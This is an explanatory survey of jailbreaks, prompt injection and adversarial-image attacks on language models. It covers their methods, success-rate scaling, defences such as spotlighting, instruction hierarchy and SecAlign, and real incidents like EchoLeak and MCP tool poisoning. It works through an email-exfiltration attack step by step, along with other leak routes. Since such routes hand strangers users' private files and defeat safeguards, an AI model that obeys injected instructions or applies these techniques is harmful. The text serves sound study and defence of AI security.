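Another approach, used by Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), is to attack one language model with another. The attacker model receives the forbidden request and writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge scores the answer. The attacker then uses the answer and the score to write a new prompt meant to score higher, and the cycle repeats. The resulting prompt is readable text, which a perplexity filter is not designed to block. A later variant explores a tree of revisions and drops the weak branches.

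These methods need only black-box access, but the early ones were fairly weak. For Llama 2 7B Chat, Andriushchenko and colleagues list success rates of 10% for PAIR and 4% for the tree search, compared with 54% for GCG. A method that rephrased requests using persuasion techniques reached 92% with ten restarts and 46% with one. Attacker models have since become standard in developers' own testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one called GPT-Red, which OpenAI uses to test and train its models.

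In multi-turn escalation, the attacker starts with an innocent question and moves towards the forbidden one in small steps, each building on the model's last answer. The attacker optimises the next message each time, and the resulting conversation may contain no message that looks alarming on its own. The model's earlier answers make the next step seem a natural continuation, much as a forced opening does. OpenAI tests for this with attackers that adjust their strategy during the conversation. If an attacker gets n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

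### Many-shot prompts and repeated sampling

In many-shot jailbreaking, which involves no search, the attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers forbidden questions, then puts the real question at the end. Language models pick up patterns from their context, so with enough examples the model answers the real question too. According to *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), the attack has worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta.

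The effect grows predictably. If p is the probability of the jailbroken answer after n examples, then roughly

−log p = C n^(−α),

where C and α depend on the model and the type of request. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* replicated this power law on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Suppose that α is 0.5 and that −log p is 8 after 4 examples, so p is about 0.03%. It then rises to 2% after 16 examples, 14% after 64 and 37% after 256. The attack therefore became practical only when developers lengthened the context that their models accept.

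Repeated sampling is cruder still. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) shuffles letters, randomly changes capitals and alters characters in a request, resubmitting new versions until one works. The attack also has image and audio versions. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered attempt at each of 159 requests succeeded 0.6% of the time. Altered versions succeeded for 41% of the requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o, 100 attempts per request cost $9 and succeeded for half of the requests.

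The alterations help mainly by adding variety. With 500 attempts on Gemini 1.5 Pro, altered prompts succeeded on 24% of requests, about 3.5 times the rate for unaltered ones. But when Hughes and colleagues resubmitted a prompt that had already worked, it worked again only about 20% of the time. Best-of-N also combines well with other attacks. Adding many-shot examples cut the attempts needed to succeed on 74% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to 274.

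Hughes and colleagues fitted the attack success rate (ASR) with another power law,

−log(ASR) = a N^(−b),

where N is the number of attempts and a and b are constants fitted for each model. If b is 0.3, ten times as many attempts halve the left-hand side. An attack that breaks 50% of requests in 1,000 attempts would break about 71% in 10,000 and 84% in 100,000. By fitting the curve to the first 1,000 attempts, they predicted text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, although they consistently underestimated the most vulnerable models.

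This slow growth fits the earlier observation that requests vary in difficulty. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)ᴺ, which shrinks exponentially with N. The average across requests falls more slowly because some requests have a very small p. If the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), the average falls as N^(−b).

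The law may not be universal. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that it did not hold for Llama 3 8B, and *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success rates follow a clean power law at all. Other researchers had reported that success grows exponentially once N is large enough, which *Escaping Alignment* attributes to the limited size of the test sets. Any finite test set has a hardest request, and once N is much larger than 1/p for that request, the remaining failures disappear exponentially. Forecasts far beyond the measured range are therefore risky.

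The attempts must also differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that this variety can come only from randomness in the prompt or in the target and its defences. If both are fixed, 10,000 attempts will all produce the same result.

### Training a model to resist

In refusal training, the basic remedy, developers give the model forbidden requests and reward it for declining. They can extend this by adding jailbreaks to the training data, which is a text version of adversarial training. A model called R2D2 was trained this way against GCG. Andriushchenko and colleagues still jailbroke it on all 50 of their requests, using a template with an example for the model to imitate, followed by random search. As with the early image detectors, resistance to one method did not carry over to another.

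Latent adversarial training tries to avoid the difficult search over text. It disturbs the vectors inside the model instead. If h is the list of numbers at some inner layer, the objective is

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, h + δ, refusal) ],

which is the formula of Mądry and colleagues with h in place of the image. Vectors can change by small amounts, so gradients work well again. However, the worst δ may not correspond to any text a user could type, and a real jailbreak may move h by more than ε.

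Circuit breakers also work on the inner vectors, but they aim to disrupt the harmful answer itself. Training compares the new vector h with the original model's vector h₀ for the same text. On harmful text it penalises

max(0, cos(h, h₀)),

which is zero once the two vectors are at right angles or further apart. On harmless text it penalises the distance ‖h − h₀‖, so that ordinary behaviour stays the same. If a jailbreak gets the model started on a harmful answer, the text should then break down into nonsense. In principle this deals with forced openings, because the protection doesn't depend on the first few words.

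In practice it helped but did not hold. Best-of-N with 10,000 attempts broke a Llama 3 8B model with circuit breakers on 52% of requests, compared with 94% for the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. (Attacks designed specifically against circuit breakers have also broken them.)

A more recent remedy is to have the model reason about the developer's policy before it answers. OpenAI's version, deliberative alignment, teaches a model the text of the rules and trains it to work out which apply. This should help with mismatched generalisation, because a model that can decode Base64 can also restate the request in plain words and judge it, so the safeguard improves along with the model's abilities. But the model reasons in the same context as the attacker's text, and reasoning alone cannot establish whether a user who claims to be a safety researcher is telling the truth.

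### Judging harmful output

All these success rates depend on how each study defined a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt at the task. Wei and colleagues counted any answer that was on topic, accurate or not. Hughes and colleagues counted any relevant information, even if incomplete, because an attacker might use fragments. Andriushchenko and colleagues counted an answer only if GPT-4 scored it 10 out of 10. A vague but willing answer might therefore count as a success in the first three studies but not in the fourth.

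Early automatic checks were much cruder. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of the phrases on a list, which included apologies, "illegal" and "Hello!". This rule counts nonsense as a success and misses attacks that produce a complete set of instructions with a warning that they are illegal.

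A language model makes a better judge, but its mistakes add up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, a request that the target model never answers harmfully has a 63% chance of at least one false success in 1,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues therefore checked every flagged answer by hand. This biased their success rate downwards, because their search stopped when the judge reported a success. If a person later overruled the judge, the request counted as a failure, although more attempts might have succeeded.

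Judges can also be less accurate on some models than on others. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that, with GPT-4 as the judge, about 20% of the reported successes on Claude 2.1 were false positives, compared with under 5% on other models. An attacker model that optimises the judge's score directly may also find answers that the judge wrongly rates as harmful.

When a jailbreak is meant to extract dangerous expertise, a better test is whether the model remains competent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looks for universal jailbreaks. According to *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), these work consistently over the many exchanges that a harmful project would require, rather than just producing a single toxic remark. The jailbroken model's answers should be nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards, which researchers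 can measure on questions with known answers. Even an accurate answer may be of little use to a novice who can't carry it out.

### Current frontier models

Most of the success rates above come from models that developers have since replaced. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found universal jailbreaks in every system AISI had tested, but the effort required had grown. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours to break those of another released six months later. The first attack used a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new technique.

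These safeguards included filters as well as training, and progress was uneven. Davies, who works at UK AISI, reports that breaking the safeguards took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that models with public weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not necessarily more robust. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for under 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). UK AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into defence.

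The number of hours experts need to find a jailbreak is a useful measure of a system's security, but it depends on how much access they have. In one collaboration, OpenAI gave UK AISI versions of its models without some guardrails, let it switch off individual safeguards, and showed it the reasoning of the internal safety monitors. An outsider without this access would probably need much longer.

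The differences between companies persisted in 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated the cost of reliably getting help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacks tested on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but others could still work. Penligent, a security company citing OpenAI's system card, reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

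OpenAI has built more of the protection into its later models themselves. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is probably real but hard to measure, because attacker models wrote the system card's fixed test prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, which puts those earlier models at a disadvantage. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, and Astra still refused at high rates. Astra also did better than earlier models against the multi-turn attackers, which were quite different from those used in training.

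Safety gains in the model itself can disappear from one version to the next. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with its biological filters switched off, refused requests about evading screening less often than earlier models tested in the same way, and did so only rarely. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request in the test. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only those would have missed the fault.

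## How prompt injection turns outside content into instructions

Training a model to refuse harmful requests may not stop a prompt injection. A request to forward an email is harmful only if it comes from someone not authorised to make it, and a language model cannot reliably tell who wrote each part of its input.

### One channel for instructions and data

As a language model processes its context, it repeatedly updates each token's vector by mixing in information from earlier tokens. In one such step, the information that token i receives is

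Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, summed over every token j up to and including i.

Here vⱼ is a vector that carries information about token j, and the weight aᵢⱼ depends on how relevant token j seems to token i. The sum includes tokens from the developer's rules, the user's question and the stranger's email, and nothing in it blocks a token because of who wrote it. Chat software inserts marker tokens between different parties' text, but the model has learned what the markers mean only from examples. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, added a source label to every token's embedding. The label gives the model better information, but the model still has to learn how to use it.

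The usual comparison is with SQL injection, for which programmers have a complete cure, the parameterised query. Instead of pasting a visitor's text into a database command, the website sends the command with a placeholder,

SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?

and passes the visitor's text separately. The database works out the structure of the command before it fills in the value, so the text can't change that structure, whatever it contains.

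The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, because the comparison suggests that both can be fixed in a similar way. In the NCSC's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C explains that a language model has no separate stage for working out a command. It only predicts the next token from all the text so far, so there is no fixed structure for a placeholder to protect. Detecting attacks, marking data and training models to give some text priority all try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology lacks. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be preventable in the way SQL injection is.

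Prompt injection is also hard to prevent because outside content is supposed to influence an assistant. A customer's name should never change what a database command does, but an email about a postponed meeting should change what the assistant puts in the calendar. Users also ask assistants to follow instructions in outside content, as in "work through the checklist Anna sent me". An assistant that could never act on anything in an email would be safe from this attack, but it would not be very useful.

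In the NCSC article, David C prefers another old idea from computer security, the confused deputy. This is a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to consider not using a language model where the remaining risk is too high.

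### The email attack, step by step

Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarise new mail, and one message is from the stranger who wants private files. The attack can then go as follows.

| Step | What happens | Where a defence could act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The stranger sends an email with an instruction in hidden text | The mail system could remove text that a person couldn't see |
| 2 | The agent's program fetches the inbox and puts the messages into the context | A filter could scan the messages, and the program could mark them as data |
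| 3 | The model takes the instruction for part of its task | Training could teach the model to ignore instructions from this source |
| 4 | The model calls a tool to find private files, and the program adds them to the context | The program could withhold tools that a summary doesn't require |
| 5 | The model calls the email tool, with the stranger as recipient and the files in the body | The program could check the recipient or ask the user |
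| 6 | The program sends the email, and the model writes a normal-looking summary | Logs could expose the transfer and help the company stop the next one |

Only step 3 depends on the model's judgement about whose instructions count. The tool calls in steps 4 and 5 have the same format as calls the user wanted. After step 4, the private files and the stranger's instruction are in the same context, and the stranger needs only a way to get the files out. The email tool is the obvious way, but if the chat window displays images from the web, the model could instead write an image link with the stolen text in its address. The user's browser would then send that text when it requested the image.

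David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases at step 2, since an attacker can reword an instruction in too many ways to list. Restrictions at steps 4 and 5 are more promising because ordinary software enforces them, so they can work even when the model follows an injected instruction. Logs may also help earlier than the table suggests, because attackers usually need several tries to refine an injection, and a series of failed tool calls could be the first sign of one.

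An attacker can spread those attempts across many people. As Anthropic points out in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a stranger can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that follows the instructions in it. Even an attack that rarely works could therefore succeed against some of them.

### The first demonstrations

The security company Preamble reported the problem to OpenAI in May 2022, describing it as a kind of command injection. It became widely known that September, when the data scientist Riley Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a text that contained an instruction to ignore the request and print something else, and GPT-3 followed the instruction. Within days, the programmer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection", after SQL injection. Twitter users soon hijacked a bot that replied automatically to posts about remote work, mostly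 to make it say absurd things.

These attacks gave the attacker little beyond embarrassing output. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes a well-known case from early 2023 with largely the same result, in which Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its system prompt. Liu typed the request into the chat, so the injection was direct and Microsoft was the only victim.

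In *Not What You've Signed Up For*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) coined the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which someone other than the user plants instructions in content the model reads. They demonstrated it on Bing Chat, which could read the web page open in a user's browser. Invisible text on a page they controlled made the chatbot try to trick the user into revealing their real name. They also built small test applications on OpenAI's models, with tools for email, search and memory. In one, an email containing injected instructions made the assistant send copies of the email to the user's contacts, so the attack could spread like a computer worm. In another, the assistant stored the injected instruction in its memory and retrieved it in a later session. A third kept fetching new instructions from the attacker's server.

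They reported no success rates, and most of the applications were their own prototypes. Still, nearly every attack researchers have since shown in commercial products has a precedent in this paper.

### Flaws in deployed products

EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Labs disclosed in June 2025, closely follows the steps of the email attack. It targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's email, chats and documents. The attacker sent an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot's search function could bring the email into the context along with confidential material.

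Microsoft had defences at several points, and Aim Labs found a way around each. A classifier scanned for injected instructions, so the instructions in the email were worded as if for the human recipient and never mentioned AI. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but not links written in a less common format. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but those included a Microsoft service that would forward the request to the attacker's server. The attacker could therefore receive anything Copilot had retrieved. Microsoft gave the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10, fixed it on its own servers, and said that it had not affected any customers.

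Tool descriptions can also carry injected instructions. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Each tool's description is added to the context so that the model knows when and how to use the tool. In April 2025 Invariant Labs, a security company, published a simple arithmetic tool whose description also contained instructions to read a private key from the user's computer and pass it as an extra argument. The coding assistant Cursor followed them, and its confirmation window did not show the user the full argument.

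A malicious tool can do harm even if the model never calls it. Its description sits in the context beside those of trusted tools, so an instruction hidden there can make the model use the trusted email tool to send all email to a different address. The supplier can also change a description after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs recommended showing users the full description and fixing each tool to a version somebody has checked. Those measures wouldn't have stopped its next demonstration, in May 2025, which used the genuine GitHub tools. A message planted in a public project led an agent to copy information from its user's private projects into a public one. The agent had permission for every step, so there was no faulty code to repair.

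Browsers with built-in agents can read any number of untrusted pages while having access to the user's accounts. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that in June 2026 the security company LayerX got several of these browsers, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, to bypass their guardrails. Priyadarshini (2026) describes in *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* tests in which four of seven popular AI browsers were vulnerable to attacks that got the agent to hand over personal data.

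Four research teams published attacks on agents within about ten days in July 2026. One team, at Manifold Security, studied Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that carries out any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, the extension did not check that the click came from the user, so any other extension could forge one with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had let Claude act without asking.

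Constantin attributes all four attacks to the same flaw, and they do all exploit an agent's access to private accounts. But the Chrome attack seems importantly different, because a few lines of ordinary code can detect a forged click. The code can check a label that browsers give real clicks, while sentences in an email have no comparable label.

Another of the July attacks poisoned an agent's memory, a method the security company Forcepoint also examined that summer. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* explains that an agent may save hidden text from a web page as a lasting "fact" and rely on it weeks later in an unrelated task. By then the page may be gone and a filter that scans incoming content will detect nothing, so someone has to find the false memory and delete it.

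### Attacks in the wild

Researchers revealed all of these product flaws through demonstrations. Evidence of actual attacks is thinner and mostly concerns less serious harm. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research preprints containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise the paper. These were real attempts to influence reviews, though nobody knows how many reviews they changed.

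The same month, an attacker slipped an instruction into Amazon's Q coding assistant for the editor VS Code to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed the altered version before withdrawing it, and said that no customer resources were affected. In August 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a popular package for JavaScript developers, did cause losses. They ran whichever AI coding assistants they found on a developer's computer and prompted them to look for passwords and keys, and the stolen data ended up in public repositories. The assistants made the theft easier, but they didn't give the attackers their initial access, because the attackers were already running their own code on those computers.

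Criminals seem to be preparing for more attacks. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that they are developing injection tools to use against agents. Successful attacks may be hard to spot, because an assistant that follows injected instructions sends email from the user's own account. SQL injection is a worrying precedent. People first described it in the 1990s, but according to David C, attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites had come to rely on databases and few of those sites had protected themselves.

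### Marking the data

The simplest defence at step 2 is to put outside content between delimiters, such as quotation marks or tags, and tell the model not to follow any instructions inside them. An attacker who knows the closing delimiter can include it in the content and write an instruction after it. To prevent this, the delimiter should be random, or the software should remove copies of it from the content. Even then, the model may follow an instruction inside the delimiters.

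Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), at Microsoft, developed stronger versions in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. One, called datamarking, replaces the spaces in outside text with an unusual character, as in "The^meeting^has^moved". Unlike a delimiter, the mark recurs at every word, so the model never gets far from a reminder of where the text came from. Another version encodes the whole text, for example in Base64, and tells the model to decode it but not obey it. Encoding gave the strongest protection, but weaker models made too many mistakes in decoding for it to be practical. (Base64 can thus hide a jailbreak from a model's safety training or help a model recognise untrusted text, depending on who uses it.)

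In tests on OpenAI's GPT models, spotlighting reduced the attack success rate from over 50% to under 2%, with little effect on how well the models did ordinary tasks. The attacks were simple attempts to make the model output a chosen keyword. Any developer can add spotlighting because it needs no retraining, but it relies on the model following instructions, which the model may not do.

### Training models to rank sources

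In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by their source. They trained it on two kinds of example. In the first, lower-ranking instructions agree with higher-ranking ones. The researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, put these at different levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. In the second, a lower-ranking instruction conflicts with a higher-ranking one, and they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one.

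They reported that the training improved resistance to system prompt extraction by 63% and resistance to jailbreaks, which it had not covered, by more than 30%. The model also refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks. Such training has to teach a fairly subtle distinction, because "reply by Friday" in an email is information the user needs in a summary, but only sometimes an instruction the assistant should carry out.

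StruQ, by Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), is closer to a parameterised SQL query. The application sends the instruction and the data separately. Ordinary code joins them with reserved marker tokens and deletes any copies of these tokens from the data, which guarantees that an attacker can't forge a marker. The researchers also train the model on examples in which the data contains an extra instruction and the correct answer ignores it. Unlike a parameterised query, this training can't guarantee that data is never treated as an instruction. In the researchers' tests, hand-written injections almost never succeeded against StruQ, but strings found by a gradient search still worked more than half the time.

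SecAlign (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) keeps the markers and changes the training. For each input x that contains an injection, it uses two answers: y₊, which follows the user's instruction, and y₋, which follows the injected one. Training minimises

−log σ( β log[π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)] ),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before training, β is a constant, and σ is the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the good answer ten times likelier and the bad one a hundred times less likely, the loss falls to about 0.41. StruQ rewards only the good answer, which leaves the bad one with whatever probability the model happens to give it, while SecAlign also pushes the bad one down directly. Its inventors reported success rates below 10% for a range of attacks, including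 some much more sophisticated than those in the training data. Later researchers have designed attacks specifically against several of these defences, with much worse results for the defenders.

All three training methods give authority to a position in the context, and rely on somebody putting each text in the right position. A user who copies a stranger's email into the chat box puts it where the user's own instructions go. This may explain a contrast in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. The model matched or beat Opus 5 on every reported injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) locates the weakness in text that users paste in themselves, and Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists pasted text among the changes from Opus 5.

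### Injection rates in current models

Frontier models resist known injections much better than they did a year ago. Some of the most detailed figures are for Claude Fable 5.1, which has since been superseded. The security company Gray Swan tested it on 37 scenarios with 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on many models. Anthropic reports that an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. The companies' models ran with different safeguards, so the comparison isn't perfectly even.

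Even with a large set of fixed attacks, the result depends on which attacks the set includes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on an earlier version of the benchmark. By September, Gray Swan had changed the mix of scenarios and attacks, and the figure for the same model was 4.8%.

For a harder test, Anthropic used Shade, a Gray Swan system that trains an attacker model on earlier Claude models and then runs it on newer ones, using the same scenarios. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1, including a separate browser test that used attacks developed on Opus 4.7. The safeguards are detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them and, in the browser, a second classifier that can block tool calls.

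| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios breached | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios breached, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Graphical interface | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

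The two coding rows differ only in the attacker. Gray Swan trained the stronger one for longer and on more varied attacks. For Opus 5, the same change raised the share of successful attempts from 2.68% to 90.93%. A low rate may therefore reflect a weak attacker as much as a robust model. Anthropic regards the stronger test as very permissive, because real attackers usually can't practise on the exact task and they risk detection if they keep trying. That is a reasonable objection to treating 57% as the everyday risk, but it applies less to a determined attacker who can buy access to the same product and practise on it.

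Many of the coding failures occurred because a filter against cyber misuse made the system more vulnerable to prompt injection. When the filter is triggered, it passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks in the stronger coding test came through that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a breach, but those requests were not a random sample, so Fable 5.1 might have done worse on the rest.

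Resistance to prompt injection in graphical interfaces has improved a great deal. In February 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time even with safeguards, according to VentureBeat, compared with 2 of 14 scenarios for Fable 5.1. Much of the improvement in browsers comes from safeguards. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that they cut the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5%. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes similar progress in a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

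In OpenAI's tests, the success rate of prompt injections depended heavily on how they reached the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that direct injections written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacker model, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Indirect injections, which arrived through tools, succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and between 2.94% and 3.32% of the time against two other versions of the model. These rates are averages over attempts in OpenAI's own test environments, so they do not estimate how often a real assistant will leak data and cannot be compared with Anthropic's figures.

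## Images and sounds altered by optimisation

An attacker who emails the assistant can attach an ordinary-looking photograph with small colour changes that make the model write something the attacker has chosen. Such images are called adversarial examples, and they were already known from image classification, where the attacker aims for a wrong label from a fixed list. With a generative model, the attacker can aim for any sentence or for a tool call.

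### The attacker's objective

Let x be the original image, δ the change to it, q the user's text, and t₁ to tₙ the tokens that the attacker wants the model to write. The attacker searches for the δ that minimises

L = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x + δ, q, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Each term in the loss is large when the model gives the next target token a low probability. If the target has 10 tokens and each has probability 0.001, the loss is about 69. If the attacker raises each probability to 0.99, the loss falls to about 0.1 and the model writes the whole target about 90% of the time.

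An attacker rarely knows what the user will type. *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) therefore optimised each image over a large set of user messages, and the images also worked with messages outside that set.

### One step from output to pixels

Attackers usually minimise this loss with projected gradient descent. At each step, the encoder E and projector P turn the current image into vectors, Z = P(E(x + δ)). The attack software then runs the language model once on Z, the user's text and the whole target. Because the input already includes the target, one run gives the probability of each target token given everything before it, and the software computes the loss from these probabilities.

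The software then works backwards from the output, where the model has a score for every token in its vocabulary. The derivative of the loss with respect to a target token's score is the token's probability minus 1. For a probability of 0.001 this is −0.999, so raising the score slightly would lower the loss by almost the same amount. The chain rule carries these derivatives back through the language model to Z, and from there to the pixels:

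∇ₓL = Aᵀ Bᵀ g.

Here g is the gradient at Z, B is the matrix of derivatives of the projector, and A is that of the encoder. The result has one number for each colour value in the image, and its sign shows which way to move that value. The update is

δ ← Π( δ − α sign(∇ₓL) ).

The sign before α is a minus because the attacker wants to lower the loss, whereas the attack inside adversarial training raises it. Suppose α is 1/255, ε is 4/255, and a colour value that began at 120 is now 123. One more step up takes it to 124. Another would take it to 125, which is outside the limit, so Π returns it to 124. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

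### Why pixels are easier to search than words

One step of projected gradient descent can adjust all 150,528 colour values of a 224 by 224 image. GCG, which searches for jailbreak suffixes, minimises nearly the same loss as the image attack, but it has to run the model on 512 candidate suffixes to change a single token.

An image also gives an attacker far more possible inputs than text does. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* that such an image takes up 32 tokens of context in the open model MiniGPT-4. It can have about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ sets of pixel values, while 32 words from a 10,000-word dictionary allow 10¹²⁸ combinations. The larger space gives an attacker who can follow a gradient more ways to succeed, though it would not help one searching blindly.

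In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) showed that the text search methods of the time often missed attacks that existed. They first used brute force on GPT-2 to build test cases in which some string of tokens was known to produce a rare output. The better of two published search methods found a solution in only 11% of these cases, and in 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. A failed text attack was therefore weak evidence that a model was robust.

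Attacks through images worked better than the text attacks of the time. Carlini and colleagues optimised images from random noise and got four open multimodal models to produce chosen toxic phrases every time, in at most 500 steps. They conjectured that better text attacks would eventually work equally well. GCG, a text attack that appeared soon afterwards, closed much of the gap for jailbreaks, though not for every goal.

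### What the 2023 attacks achieved

Qi and colleagues jailbroke MiniGPT-4 with an image they had optimised to make 66 insulting sentences more likely as output. They gave the model this image together with 40 harmful requests, many of them on other subjects. Without the attack, the model gave harmful answers to 50% of requests about violence and crime and 49% of requests for disinformation, so its safety training was already weak. With the strongest version of the image, whose pixels could be changed without limit, the rates rose to 84% and 91%.

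None of the 66 sentences explained how to commit a crime, yet the image made the model more likely to give such instructions. Qi and colleagues compare this to prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a model to a new task by optimising part of its input instead of its weights. A few examples can be enough to change the model's behaviour broadly. The researchers' equivalent text attack took about 12 times as much computation and was less effective.

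Bailey and colleagues tested attacks closer to the email attack. They had three goals, which they tested on a version of the open model LLaVA built from the image encoder CLIP and Llama 2 13B Chat. The first was to make the model write an exact sentence that directed the user to a website. The second was to make it write a call to an email tool that would send a copy of the user's own message to the attacker's address. The third was a jailbreak.

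| Largest change per colour value | Exact sentence | Email tool call | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| GCG text instead of an image | 13.5% | 0% | 82% |

The tool call is hard to trigger because the image has to make the model reproduce a template exactly and copy into it a message that the attacker has never seen. GCG often got the model to produce parts of the template but never a working call, though it worked about as well as the images for jailbreaking.

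An attacker may control only part of what the model sees, such as an advertisement on a page that a browser agent captures in a screenshot. Bailey and colleagues tested this by altering only a square in a fixed position that covered 7% of the image. The model produced the exact sentence 95% of the time but made the tool call only 4% of the time. When the square could appear anywhere, it had to cover about half of the image to produce the sentence reliably, and at that size it never produced the tool call.

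### When the change has to be invisible

The limit ε matters only if somebody will look at the picture. A user attempting a jailbreak can submit pure noise, so Qi and colleagues conclude that defences designed for small changes no longer apply. In the email attack, the user may never open the picture, and if they do, they may mistake coloured static for a damaged file.

Invisibility matters more to attackers who need people to pass a picture on, or to post it where many assistants will encounter it. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes changes of 2/255 as completely imperceptible and changes of 4/255 as noticeable to someone paying close attention. In the tests by Bailey and colleagues, attacks mostly failed at 2/255 and mostly succeeded at 4/255.

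A looser limit on changes to the image doesn't always produce a better attack. Bailey and colleagues' jailbreak worked 92% of the time with a limit of 8/255 but 64% with no limit. They suspect that the unlimited search optimised too strongly for its proxy goal, making the model open with a phrase of agreement, and that the model then stopped without answering the question.

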